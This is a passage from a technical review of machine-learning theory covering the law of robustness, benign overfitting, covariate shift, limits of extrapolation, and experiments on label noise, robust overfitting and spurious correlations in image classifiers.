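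The theorem assumes that the labels lie between $-1$ and 1, that the parameters are not enormous, and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. Isoperimetry means that a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Precisely, a distribution is $c$-isoperimetric if for every bounded function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ and every $t \ge 0$,

$$P\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\le 2\exp\left(-\frac{dt^2}{2cL^2}\right).$$

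With $d = 1{,}000$, $c = 1$ and $L = 1$, the function differs from its average by 0.2 or more on at most about four inputs in a billion. Inputs spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 satisfy the condition for some constant $c$, and so do normally distributed inputs with variance $1/d$ in every direction. Inputs on some curved surfaces inside a larger space also satisfy it, with the dimension of the surface in place of $d$. The theorem also covers mixtures of a moderate number of isoperimetric distributions.

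### Why a smooth function rarely fits noise

The proof starts with a single function, chosen before anyone sees the data. Suppose again that there are 1,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, that the labels are coin flips of $+1$ and $-1$, and that $c$ and $L$ are both 1. If the function's average is zero or below, its value must be at least 1 above that average at every example labeled $+1$. By isoperimetry, the probability of this at a random input is at most $2e^{-500}$. About 500 examples have that label, so the chance that the function fits them all is at most about $e^{-250{,}000}$. If the average is above zero, the same argument applies to the examples labeled $-1$. In general, the exponent is proportional to $nd/L^2$.

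By a union bound, the chance that at least one of $N$ functions fits the data is at most $N$ times the largest chance for any one of them. A collection of such smooth functions therefore needs about $e^{250{,}000}$ members before a fit becomes likely. Without the smoothness requirement, a function can match 1,000 coin flips with probability $2^{-1{,}000}$, or about $e^{-693}$, so about $e^{693}$ functions might be enough. The exponent for smooth functions is about 360 times as large, and this ratio grows in proportion to $d$.

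A model with $p$ adjustable parameters can represent infinitely many functions, but nearby parameter settings give nearly the same function, so Bubeck and Sellke check only a fine grid of settings. The size of this grid is exponential in $p$, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent. A smooth fit is unlikely unless $p$ is at least of order $nd/L^2$, and solving for $L$ gives the law. For approximate fits, they show that any model with training error below the noise level must correlate with the noise in the labels. A function that is nearly constant on the training inputs can barely correlate with the noise, because the noise averages out.

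The grid argument needs the limit on parameter size. Without it, a single parameter could encode a huge number of functions in its digits. Bubeck and Sellke constructed a three-layer network with enormous weights for which the law fails. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that the law holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, however large their weights. Wherever such a network bends, its slope changes by at most $2L$, so a smooth network can always be rewritten with moderate weights. The result settles the 2020 conjecture for ReLU networks, up to a logarithmic factor.

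### A smooth fit can exist without training finding it

The law is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. It implies that a model with far fewer than $nd$ parameters cannot fit the noise smoothly, but a model with more parameters can still be arbitrarily steep. The theorem does not address which fit training will find.

It is easy to write down a smooth fit with about $nd$ parameters. Bubeck and colleagues use one ReLU neuron for each training example:

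$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n 10\,y_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i\cdot x-0.9).$$

Each neuron is active only near its own training input, where it reproduces the label, noise included. The whole network is smooth, with a Lipschitz constant of 10 on the sphere, but it is a lookup table that doesn't predict the labels of new inputs. With a million training inputs in 1,000 dimensions, the chance that a new input activates any neuron is below $10^{-350}$, so the network outputs zero on practically every new input.

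The Lipschitz constant also measures only the slope at the steepest point, not how often steep points occur. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the labels while its average squared slope is exponentially small. So even when the law forces a model to be steep somewhere, natural inputs may practically never land there. A small attack may not reach the steep region either. In the lookup table, for example, a typical new input is about 1.3 from the nearest training input.

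If a developer did have a model with a small Lipschitz constant, isoperimetry would also limit its rare large errors on natural inputs. When the true function has a Lipschitz constant of $L^*$, the error $f - f^*$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L+L^*$. With $d=1{,}000$ and $c=L=L^*=1$, the error differs from its average by 0.5 or more on at most about five inputs in 100 trillion. Like the exponential bound for linear rules, this bound holds whether or not the model interpolates, and the number of parameters does not appear in it.

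A small model can also avoid the law's limit by not fitting the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training when the error reaches the noise level removes the need for a large model, and they cite experiments in which early stopping improved robustness.

They call the relation between the law and error on new, attacked inputs a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) begins to address it by proving that if a model fits the noise exactly, its adversarial test error exceeds its adversarial training error by at least $\sigma^2 - L^2\rho^2$. This bound is positive only for fairly smooth models, and it never exceeds the noise variance, which is part of every model's test error. It is also a lower bound, so it does not limit how badly a large model can fail.

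### Whether benign overfitting contradicts the law

Hao and Zhang write that their theorem on diverging adversarial risk disproves a "seemingly natural conjecture" drawn from this law, that benign overfitting with many parameters also helps robustness. The theorem does show that extra parameters are not enough for robustness, but it doesn't contradict the law. A counterexample to the law would be a small model that fits noise smoothly, whereas Hao and Zhang found a large model that fits it steeply. Their theorem also concerns particular training rules, while the law covers every model in a class, regardless of how it is found.

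Their linear model does not count as large under the law, because a linear rule has one parameter per input dimension. Adding weak directions increases $p$ and $d$ equally, so the bound $\sqrt{nd/p}$ stays at $\sqrt n$. In the worked example, the weak part of an input has a length of about 3.2. Rescaling those parts to length 1 raises the Lipschitz constant of the stored noise from 10 to about 32. The law's bound for 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, is $\sqrt{1{,}000}$, also about 32. The minimum-norm rule therefore stores its noise about as smoothly as the law allows, but it is still vulnerable.

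Hao and Zhang's result for very wide networks is a better test, because a network can gain neurons while the input dimension stays fixed. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, show that the outcome in that setting depends on the model. They measure sensitivity, the slope at a new input multiplied by the input's length. Sensitivity describes typical inputs, unlike the Lipschitz constant.

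For random features models, networks in which only the last layer is trained, they prove that sensitivity at a new input is at least of order $n^{1/6}$ with high probability. This holds for any number of neurons, provided the input dimension is high enough and the activation function is suitable, such as tanh. In the neural tangent kernel regime, however, they prove that an activation function that treats positive and negative values alike gives a robust model once $p$ reaches about $nd$. This does not conflict with Hao and Zhang's result, which rests on different assumptions about the data. In experiments with random features on synthetic data, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures, tanh also gave much higher sensitivity than a squaring activation. Two models of the same size, fitted to the same data, can thus differ greatly in robustness.

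### Guesses for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke also tried to apply the law to real image collections, in a discussion they call highly speculative. The main difficulty is estimating the dimension, because MNIST's images of digits vary in far fewer ways than their 784 pixels would allow. Studies they cite put the effective dimension slightly above 10. Bubeck and Sellke assume a value between 15 and 150, which with 60,000 images gives $nd$ between about $10^6$ and $10^7$.

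Bubeck and Sellke compare this with experiments by Madry and colleagues, who trained networks of several sizes to withstand attacks on MNIST. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The prediction is somewhat high, but closer than the 60,000 given by the classical rule of one parameter per example. The comparison is also loose because the experiments measured accuracy on attacked test images, not training error and a Lipschitz constant, and limited the change to each pixel instead of the total distance. For the law's noise level, Bubeck and Sellke substitute the couple of percent of test images that good models get wrong.

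ImageNet has about 14 million images with roughly 200,000 values each. Bubeck and Sellke guess that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude below 200,000, and estimate that a robust model would need $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters. Networks trained robustly on ImageNet at the time had $10^8$ to $10^9$, so they suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because networks were too small.

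That suggestion depends almost entirely on the guessed dimension. One of the studies they cite estimates that ImageNet has a dimension of about 40, which would give only about $6\times10^8$ parameters, within the range of networks that already existed. They chose a higher number because data confined to a small region of radius $r$ behave as though their dimension were $d/r^2$. Raising 40 to 2,000 this way would require a radius of about 0.14.

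The proved constants do not support these figures. In *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, Peter (2026) derives a version of the law with explicit but unoptimized constants. Even if every MNIST pixel counts as a dimension and $c = 1$, that version forces a Lipschitz constant above 1 only for models with fewer than about 50 parameters. Predictions in the millions assume that the constant in the bound is about 1 and ignore the logarithms.

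### Inputs without isoperimetry

Isoperimetry is hard to check for real data. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped it and assumed only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. Their first bound applies to models with $p$ parameters of moderate size, and their second to every function, with any number of parameters:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ge \text{constant}\times\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n}{p}}, \qquad \mathrm{Lip}(f)\ge \text{constant}\times\varepsilon\, n^{1/d},$$

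with logarithms again left out of the first. The factor $d$ is missing there because a smooth function need not be nearly constant on arbitrary inputs. Wu and colleagues conclude that a number of parameters of order $n$, instead of $nd$, may be enough for a smooth fit on general data. But a weaker lower bound doesn't show that smaller models succeed, and for isoperimetric inputs the original requirement still stands. They also present the bound as confirming the 2020 conjecture, which is a misreading, since $k$ in $\sqrt{n/k}$ counts neurons. In terms of parameters, the conjectured bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt d$.

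The first bound adds very little. Following an observation by Wu and colleagues, Peter proves that fitting below the noise level requires at least on the order of $n\varepsilon^2$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors. With that many parameters, $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/p}$ is about 1, and it falls as the model grows.

The bound for all functions holds because neighboring training inputs in a bounded region get closer together as the data grow, at distances of about $n^{-1/d}$, while their noisy labels still differ. A function that fits those labels must therefore be steep, however many parameters it has. In high dimensions, however, this effect appears only with an enormous amount of data. For MNIST's 60,000 images, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.01 with 784 dimensions and about 2 with 15.

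Peter weakens isoperimetry less drastically, allowing the values of smooth functions to have exponential tails, which are heavier than those of a bell curve. The rate $\sqrt{nd/p}$ still holds, but only for models in which $p$ times a logarithmic factor is at most about $61n$. In high dimensions, this limit is far below $nd$. The theorem therefore still rules out smooth fits by models with about one parameter per example, but it no longer shows that a smooth fit requires $nd$ parameters. Peter also proves that some limit of this kind is unavoidable.

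### The price of robustness for classifiers

A classifier's output jumps from one label to another, so it has no useful Lipschitz constant. Many classifiers first compute a numerical score, but doubling every score doubles the score function's Lipschitz constant without changing any label. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest input that gets a different label.

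They keep isoperimetry and assume a finite class of classifiers, with $p$ now standing for the logarithm of its size. This still roughly counts parameters: a network with a million 16-bit parameters belongs to a class whose logarithm is at most about 11 million. Suppose that $p \ge n$ and that even the best classifier in the class has some true error, because of label noise or because the class is too limited. Under mild conditions on the shape of the decision regions, every classifier whose training error is clearly below that best error has a class stability of at most order

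$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}},$$

or of order $1/\sqrt d$ if that is larger. The required size is therefore $nd$ again. Without the conditions on the decision regions, their bound weakens to $p/(n\sqrt d)$, which requires only about $n\sqrt d$.

The robust linear classifier of Chen and colleagues is consistent with the law, even though it memorizes wrong labels with only $d$ parameters. In the small case with 20 examples in 10,000 dimensions, an attacker had to move an input by nearly 7 to change the answer. The inputs have a length of about 100, so the relative distance is 0.07, which is below the 0.22 given by $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$. A classifier can therefore withstand attacks that are small in absolute terms and still have low stability by the law's measure.

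For infinite classes, von Berg and colleagues have to use a smooth score again, because otherwise a tiny change in one parameter could flip every answer. They replace class stability with the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant. This ratio is never larger than class stability. The required number of parameters is again of order $nd$.

They also trained networks of various widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until they fitted at least 99% of the training examples. Stability rose with width and then leveled off. On CIFAR-10, stability followed the same pattern as test accuracy, which was only around 50% for the fully connected networks. They estimated each distance by strengthening an attack until the answer changed, so a better attack might have found a shorter distance. Whether enough parameters guarantee stability under suitable training remains open.

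Class stability describes typical inputs better than a Lipschitz constant does, but because it is an average, it can hide rare failures. If one input in a million lies on the decision boundary and all the others are at distance 1, the class stability is 0.999999. Class stability also doesn't measure whether the answers are correct, so a classifier that confidently mislabels a rare type of input can have high stability.

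## Theory: inputs from a different distribution

A model in use often meets inputs unlike its training data, even when nobody is trying to fool it. *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Hao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that learns to predict men's weight from their height in one country, which people then use in a country where men are taller. If height and weight are related in the same way in both countries, this is covariate shift. If the correct answers change too, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it concept shift.

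For a linear rule, the new covariance simply takes the place of the old one in the formula for standard risk. If $w = \hat\theta-\theta^*$ is the mistake in the weights, the average squared error on the new inputs is

$$R_{\text{new}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\left[(x^\top w)^2\right] = w^\top\,\Sigma_{\text{new}}\,w,$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{new}}$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the new inputs.

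In the worked example, the stored noise has a squared length of 100 but adds only 0.001 to the risk, because each weak direction has a variance of 0.00001. If that variance is a hundred times larger when the rule is used, the stored noise adds 0.1. The total risk then rises from 0.002 to 0.101, and a typical error rises from 0.045 to 0.32. If the variance is 0.01, the stored noise alone adds 1, and the rule does no better than always predicting zero.

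A hundredfold increase in the strong direction's variance would also add about 0.1 to the risk. But the variance of the correct answers would increase by the same factor, so the error would stay small by comparison. The weak directions don't affect the correct answers, so increasing their variance increases only the error.

Rules that don't interpolate also suffer from shifts. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, give the error of ordinary least squares with $p$ dimensions and $n > p+1$ examples as

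$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n-p-1}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{\text{new variance in direction } i}{\text{old variance in direction } i}.$$

With 10 dimensions, 1,000 examples and noise of variance 1, the error is about 0.01. It rises to 0.11 if the variance of the test inputs grows a hundredfold in a single direction. Interpolation also fits a large amount of noise in directions that barely affect error on the training distribution. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) describes benign overfitting in neural networks similarly, as noise trapped in "test-invisible directions". On a new distribution, the noise in those directions can increase the error.

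The effect of a change in the inputs depends heavily on whether the training data include it. Imanov and colleagues show that if a change to $k$ directions of the covariance affects both training and use, it moves the error from fitting noise by at most $3k/n$ times the noise variance, however large the change is. If one weak direction in the example had a variance of 1,000 in both, the error would move by at most 0.003. If it had that variance only in use, the stored noise would add about 0.1 to the error on average, and this increase would grow without limit as the variance grew.

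### Shifts that help and shifts that hurt

Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, work out which shifts raise the risk of a minimum-norm interpolator. They assume that the training covariance satisfies the benign conditions, that the true function is linear, and that the old and new inputs have the same principal directions. The inputs' components must also be independent and sub-Gaussian. Suppose that the shift multiplies the variance of the $k$ strong directions by $\alpha$ and that of the weak directions by $\beta$. Up to constants, the error from fitting noise becomes

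$$\sigma^2\left(\alpha\,\frac{k}{n}+\beta\,\frac{n}{R_k}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $R_k$ is the effective rank of the weak directions. They call a shift beneficial if it lowers the risk and malignant if it raises it, and they concentrate on the noise part, which dominates in their experiments.

The shift is beneficial if both variances fall and malignant if both rise. When one rises and the other falls, whether the shift is beneficial or malignant depends on the degree of overparameterization, measured by $R_k/n$. The table shows the error from noise for different numbers of weak directions in the worked example, with their summed training variance kept at 10.

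| Weak directions | No shift | Strong variance × 2, weak × 0.1 | Strong variance × 0.1, weak × 2 | Weak variance × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.020 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 | 0.10 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0011 | 0.0020 | 0.0003 | 0.011 |

With 100,000 weak directions, the stored noise causes most of the error, so the change in the weak variance determines a shift's effect. With ten million, most of the error comes from estimating the strong weight, and the same two shifts have the opposite effects.

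The last column shows why Mallinar and colleagues conclude that overparameterization improves robustness. The risk goes to zero as long as $\beta$ grows more slowly than $R_k/n$, so more weak directions allow a larger shift. But this conclusion depends on measuring the shift relative to the training variance, which shrinks as the number of weak directions grows. The squared length of the stored noise is 100 in every row, so if each weak direction had a variance of 0.001 in use, regardless of their number, the stored noise would add 0.1 in every row.

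They also tested linear interpolators on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Blurring the test images reduced the variance in weak directions and improved accuracy, while adding random pixel noise increased that variance and reduced accuracy. The theory predicts both results, even though the images don't meet several of its assumptions.

Three-layer neural networks followed the linear pattern only when the inputs had more dimensions than there were training examples. With fewer dimensions than examples, even the supposedly beneficial shifts increased the error, regardless of the network's width. Larger image networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 behaved the same way. This seriously limits the theory's practical relevance because, as Mallinar and colleagues note, deep learning usually has many parameters but not more input dimensions than examples.

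### New inputs that vary in the weak directions

The requirement that old and new inputs share their principal directions is restrictive. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, drop it and allow the new inputs to have any covariance. Their bound on the error from noise has the same two terms, with $\alpha$ replaced by the average ratio of new to old variance over the strong directions, and $\beta$ replaced by

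$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_{\text{weak}}\,\Sigma_{\text{new, weak}})}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_{\text{weak}}^2)}.$$

When all the weak directions have the same training variance, as in the worked example, this is the new total weak variance divided by the old total. So it does not matter how the new variance is spread. A new total of 1,000 adds 0.1 to the expected risk whether it is spread over a million directions or concentrated in one, provided the choice of direction does not depend on the training noise.

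If these ratios and two similar ones for the bias stay bounded, the risk falls as fast as it would without a shift. Overfitting therefore stays benign when the new data lie mainly where the training data vary strongly.

Otherwise the risk can be much higher, and a ridge penalty is only a partial remedy. Tang and colleagues show this with a few strong directions of variance 1 and roughly $\sqrt n$ weak directions whose variances are proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. In use, every direction has variance 1. They prove that ridge regression then has a risk of at least order $1/\sqrt n$, whatever the penalty. A short calculation explains the rate. If the noise variance and the length of the true weight vector are both 1, a penalty $\lambda$ adds about $(\lambda/n)^2$ to the error in the strong directions and leaves noise of about $n/\lambda^2$ in the weak ones. The two are equal at $\lambda = n^{3/4}$,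 where each is $1/\sqrt n$. (This case has fewer directions than examples when $n$ is large, so no linear rule could fit noisy labels exactly. The result is about ridge regression, not interpolation.)

For such shifts they recommend principal component regression. It uses half of the data to find the $k$ strongest directions and the other half to fit a linear rule in those directions only. In the case above, its risk is of order $1/n$. With 10,000 examples, that is about 0.0001, ignoring constants, compared with 0.01 for the best ridge penalty.

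The difference is also large in the worked example. The table below comes from direct calculation, using a ridge penalty close to the best penalty for the middle column. Always predicting zero gives a risk of 1 in every column.

| Method | Risk without shift | Weak variance × 100 | Weak variance raised to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 0.002 | 0.10 | 100 |
| Ridge regression, penalty 50 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 2.8 |
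| Principal component regression | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

The interpolator and principal component regression perform equally well on the training distribution, so a developer who tested them on held-out examples from that distribution would have no reason to prefer one to the other. Yet their risks differ by a factor of several thousand after the largest shift.

Principal component regression has this advantage only if the strong directions stand out clearly and carry nearly all of the true signal. Suppose one weak direction in the example also had a true weight of 1. In training it would move the correct answer by about 0.003, far less than the label noise, and no method could reliably detect it. Even someone who knew which direction to examine would estimate its weight with a standard error of 10, and reducing that to 0.1 would take ten million examples. If this direction had variance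 1 in use, ignoring it would add 1 to the risk.

### Learning from a few examples of the new distribution

A developer who has some labeled examples from the new distribution can combine them with the old data. Kim, Kim and Park (2025) do this in two steps in *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*. They first fit the minimum-norm interpolator to the old data. Then, among all linear rules that fit the new examples exactly, they choose the one closest to the first rule. The final rule follows the new data in the directions the new examples span and keeps the old rule in the remaining directions.

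Their analysis also lets the true weights differ between the two distributions. When every input direction has variance 1, the two-step rule has a lower expected risk than an interpolator fitted only to the new examples exactly when

$$\frac{\|\theta_{\text{new}}\|^2-\|\theta_{\text{old}}-\theta_{\text{new}}\|^2}{\sigma^2} > \frac{p}{p-n_{\text{old}}-1},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance in the old data. For example, take 1,000 dimensions, noise of variance 1, a new weight vector of squared length 10 and a squared difference of 4. The left side is 6, so the old data help as long as there are at most 832 old examples, and about 590 is best. With 50 new examples, the risk then falls from 9.6 to 7.6, which is still poor, since always predicting zero gives 10. Beyond 832 old examples, the old rule gets so close to the peak of the double descent curve that its noise outweighs what it contributes.

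Covariate shift can even help. If the old inputs have the same principal directions as the new ones but $\alpha$ times the variance in each, the noise carried over from the old data shrinks by a factor of $\alpha$ and the bias stays the same. Kim and colleagues call this a "free-lunch" shift. The dangerous case is the reverse, where the new inputs vary more than the old ones. Kim and colleagues' risk bounds assume a fixed limit on how much more the new inputs can vary. The two-step rule also retains all the noise that comes from fitting the new examples.

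A simpler approach is to fit one minimum-norm interpolator to both datasets. *Generalization error of min-norm interpolators in transfer learning* (2024) shows that a larger covariate shift between the datasets improves this pooled rule in some settings and worsens it in others. In simulations by Kim and colleagues with large shifts, the pooled rule did very badly, while the two-step rule usually beat an interpolator fitted to the new data alone. The exception was one old dataset whose principal directions did not match those of the new data, and cross-validation on the new examples detected this problem.

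### Why more parameters can help

Some results are more favorable to large models. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington study random features models, whose first layer stays random, as the numbers of examples, input dimensions and features grow in proportion. The inputs are Gaussian, and the true function is linear, with random weights of the same typical size in every direction.

They call a shift hard if it moves variance from directions in which the training inputs varied a lot toward directions in which they varied little, without reducing the total. For hard shifts that leave the total variance unchanged, and for models with more features than examples, they prove that adding features never raises the error on shifted inputs or widens the gap between that error and the error on ordinary inputs. Across models with different numbers of features, error on shifted inputs plotted against error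 on ordinary inputs falls on a straight line with a slope of at least 1, so an improvement on ordinary inputs brings at least as large an improvement on shifted ones. Other researchers have measured similar lines for image classifiers.

These results compare larger models with smaller ones. The input distribution stays fixed as the number of features grows, so the extra features mainly average out the randomness of the first layer and move the model away from the double descent peak. The error generally levels off above zero because the number of examples stays proportional to the number of dimensions. Adding features is therefore different from adding weak input directions, and the larger model can still do badly after the shift.

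Tuning the ridge penalty can remove the peak, but the tuning may require data from the new distribution. In calculations by Tripuraneni and colleagues, adding features never raised the error when they tuned the penalty on shifted inputs, but a bump remained for sufficiently hard shifts when they tuned it on unshifted inputs. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) similarly shows that the optimally tuned risk of linear ridge regression moves in only one direction as the ratio of dimensions to examples grows, even under shift, if the penalty is allowed to be negative.

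Hao and colleagues analyze a random features model under benign conditions. The shift adds a random vector $\delta$ to each input, with a variance comparable to that of the input itself. As the data grow, the standard risk goes to zero, but the worst risk over the allowed shifts stays above a constant multiple of

$$\sigma^2\tau\left(\frac{p}{m}+\text{share of input variance in the weak directions}\right),$$

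where $\tau$ limits the size of the shift, $p$ is the number of input dimensions and $m$ the number of hidden units. More hidden units reduce only the first part. If the weak directions hold 90% of the variance, going from $m=p$ to $m=10p$ lowers the sum in parentheses from 1.9 to 1.0, and it can never fall below 0.9. Averaging the predictions of several independently built models has a similar effect to adding hidden units.

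The theorem also requires $p$ to be at least $n^4$, which is a trillion dimensions for 1,000 examples. The simulations fell far short of this condition, with 40 examples in 40 dimensions, but larger models and averaging still reduced the error under shift.

This differs from Hao and Zhang's result on deliberate changes, where the adversarial risk of benignly overfitted models grows without limit. Here $\delta$ is independent of the input and the training data, so the contributions of the stored noise values still mostly cancel. In the worked example, a random change has to be about a thousand times as long as a deliberate one to have the same typical effect. Shifts in real use may fall between these two cases. They aren't chosen to cause mistakes, but the inputs can come to depend on the model when users keep the answers they like and rephrase the questions that gave bad ones.

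### Where the training distribution puts no probability

For any model, linear or not, if no input is more than $B$ times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one, the risk grows by at most a factor of $B$. This bound still allows rare failures to become common. If a shift makes a one-in-a-billion error of 1,000 a million times as common, its contribution to the squared-error risk rises from 0.001 to 1,000.

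In high dimensions this bound is usually useless. When the weak variance in the worked example rises a hundredfold, a typical new input has a length of about 32, compared with 3.3 in training. The training distribution would almost never produce such an input, so $B$ is effectively infinite. The linear rule's typical error on these inputs is still only 0.32, because the true function is also linear.

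Without an assumption of that kind, there is no limit to the error. Suppose that all training inputs lie between 0 and 1, and consider

$$f(x) = x,$$
$$g(x) = x + M\max(0,\,x-1).$$

The two functions agree on every possible training input, but at $x=2$ they differ by $M$, which can be any number. We cannot distinguish them by collecting more training data, adding parameters, using a ridge penalty or changing whether the model fits the noise. The same problem arises with linear functions if one input coordinate is always zero in training. The minimum-norm rule gives that coordinate a weight of zero, which may be wrong by any amount.

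*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) proves a general result for cases where the true function may be any continuous function and new inputs can fall in some open region outside the range of the training inputs. For every continuous predictor and every number $c$, some true function fits the entire training distribution but makes the predictor's worst-case squared error at least $c$ higher than the best possible.

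The same work shows which assumptions restore a guarantee. If the true function's values on the training inputs determine it everywhere, the guarantee holds however far away the new inputs are. This is the case for a linear function when the training inputs vary in every direction. A weaker guarantee holds when the predictor and the true function both have slopes of at most $K$. If they match on the training range, they differ by at most $2K\rho$ at a distance $\rho$ outside it. With $K=1$, the squared error is at most 0.04 at a distance of 0.1 but can reach 400 at a distance of 10.

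Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, sort the usual assumptions for extrapolation into three groups: a fixed formula for the function, a general property such as smoothness or periodicity, and a known mechanism such as a physical law. They propose an assumption of the second kind, that the function's derivatives are no more extreme outside the training range than inside it. This assumption gives upper and lower bounds on the function's value at every new input, and the gap between them generally widens farther from the data.

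Even a mild-looking assumption of this kind can fail. Suppose the true function is $x^2$ and the training inputs cover the interval from 0 to 1, where its slope runs from 0 to 2. If we apply Pfister and Bühlmann's assumption to the slope, the value at $x=2$ must lie between 1 and 3, but it is actually 4. If we apply it to the second derivative, which is 2 everywhere, we get exactly 4. No amount of data from the training interval can show which version is right.

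## Controlled experiments on neural networks

The theorems don't establish which of these failures occur in trained networks. Researchers can investigate this by building the cause into the training data, whether by flipping labels, choosing the rare group or planting the harmful behavior. They then know what to look for after training and can measure it alongside average error.

### Noise profiles

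Whether overfitting is benign depends on how test error changes as the training set grows, so a single test score can't confirm it. Mallinar and colleagues therefore plotted what they call noise profiles. They flipped a share of the training labels, trained a model, measured its error against correct test labels, and repeated this with more data. If the overfitting is tempered, the error settles at a level that rises with the share of flipped labels.

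Suppose there are two labels and someone flips 20% of them. Copying the nearest example's label interpolates the training data and is tempered, with an error of about 20%. A majority vote among eleven nearby examples with the same true label does not interpolate, and it is wrong only about 1% of the time. If the number of examples in the vote grows slowly with the data, the error goes to zero.

Neural networks that interpolated behaved more like the copying rule. Mallinar and colleagues trained a large image classifier to an exact fit on 5,000 to 40,000 pictures from a two-category version of CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). Its error rose with the share of flipped labels, and even slight label noise caused errors that more data did not eliminate. The same pattern appeared with handwritten digits, house numbers, and even an artificial problem where the correct label was always the same.

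On a two-category version of MNIST, a network stopped after one pass through the data approached zero error despite the flipped labels, while the same architecture was tempered when trained to an exact fit. A single training run can therefore go from nearly benign to tempered as the network starts to memorize the noise.

The average error in these experiments does not go to zero, which undercuts a premise of the benign overfitting theorems for ordinary networks. The experiments provide little direct evidence about rare failures, since a noise profile counts mistakes without regard to severity, and the extra mistakes here are common. The datasets were of moderate size, and the label flips were uniformly random, unlike most human labeling errors. Mallinar and colleagues left open whether interpolating networks might overfit benignly on other tasks. Joshi and colleagues, studying one-dimensional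 networks, and Karhadkar and colleagues, studying smooth functions, later proved that average error also stays above the best possible in those settings when the input dimension is fixed.

### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, continuing past an exact fit often does little damage to test accuracy. But in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that after a certain point in adversarial training, the network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images but gets worse at resisting attacks on new ones. They call this robust overfitting.

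The table shows the share of test pictures that an attacker could get misclassified. The attacker could change each pixel by about 3% of its range, or half that for ImageNet.

| Pictures | Lowest error under attack during training | Error under attack at the end |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% |

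On CIFAR-10, error was lowest shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Error still rose afterward when the cuts were more gradual.

The lowest errors in the table come from using the test set to choose a model, which a developer shouldn't do. But a small held-out set works almost as well. With 1,000 held-out pictures, Rice and colleagues chose a stopping point for a smaller CIFAR-10 network that gave 46.9% error under attack, compared with 46.7% at the best possible stopping point. Training the same network to the end with a penalty on its weights gave 53% or more, and two methods of altering the training pictures gave about 49%. The only clear improvement on early stopping alone came from combining it with many extra pictures labeled by another classifier, which lowered the error to 40.2%.

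Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress in the field. Researchers regarded the 43.4% error reported for a method called TRADES as a substantial advance. With the same architecture and attack, plain adversarial training reached 42.3% when Rice and colleagues stopped it at the right time.

Error under attack generally fell as the networks got wider (after a double descent peak), both at the best stopping point and at the end of training. Longer training raised this error at every width. Both changes allow a closer fit to the training data, yet they had opposite effects on robustness, so robust overfitting is not evidence against large models.

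Later experiments rule out the explanation that the networks are too limited to fit the data robustly. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 that fitted CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. For one of them, nearly every training picture had a guarantee that no change of length 1 could alter its classification. Accuracy on new pictures was much worse for every size of change. The law of robustness concerns whether a smooth fit to the training data is possible. Training found one here, but much of the protection was limited to the training pictures. This training took 3,000 passes through the data, and more data might give a different result.

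*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) reports that robust overfitting affects both training against the worst change to each input and training against the worst nearby distribution of inputs.

### Small groups

A model with good average accuracy can do badly on some inputs even without an attacker. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studies groups of inputs for which a usually reliable clue points to the wrong answer.

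Sagawa and colleagues trained models on two tasks. The first was to tell whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair. Most of the blond people in the training data were women, so a model could use gender as a clue, and blond men made up less than 1% of the pictures. The second was to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds when the background usually matched the bird. The researchers gave each group, such as blond men, the same total weight in training, which is a standard way to make rare groups count more. They varied the model's size and recorded its error on the group where it did worst.

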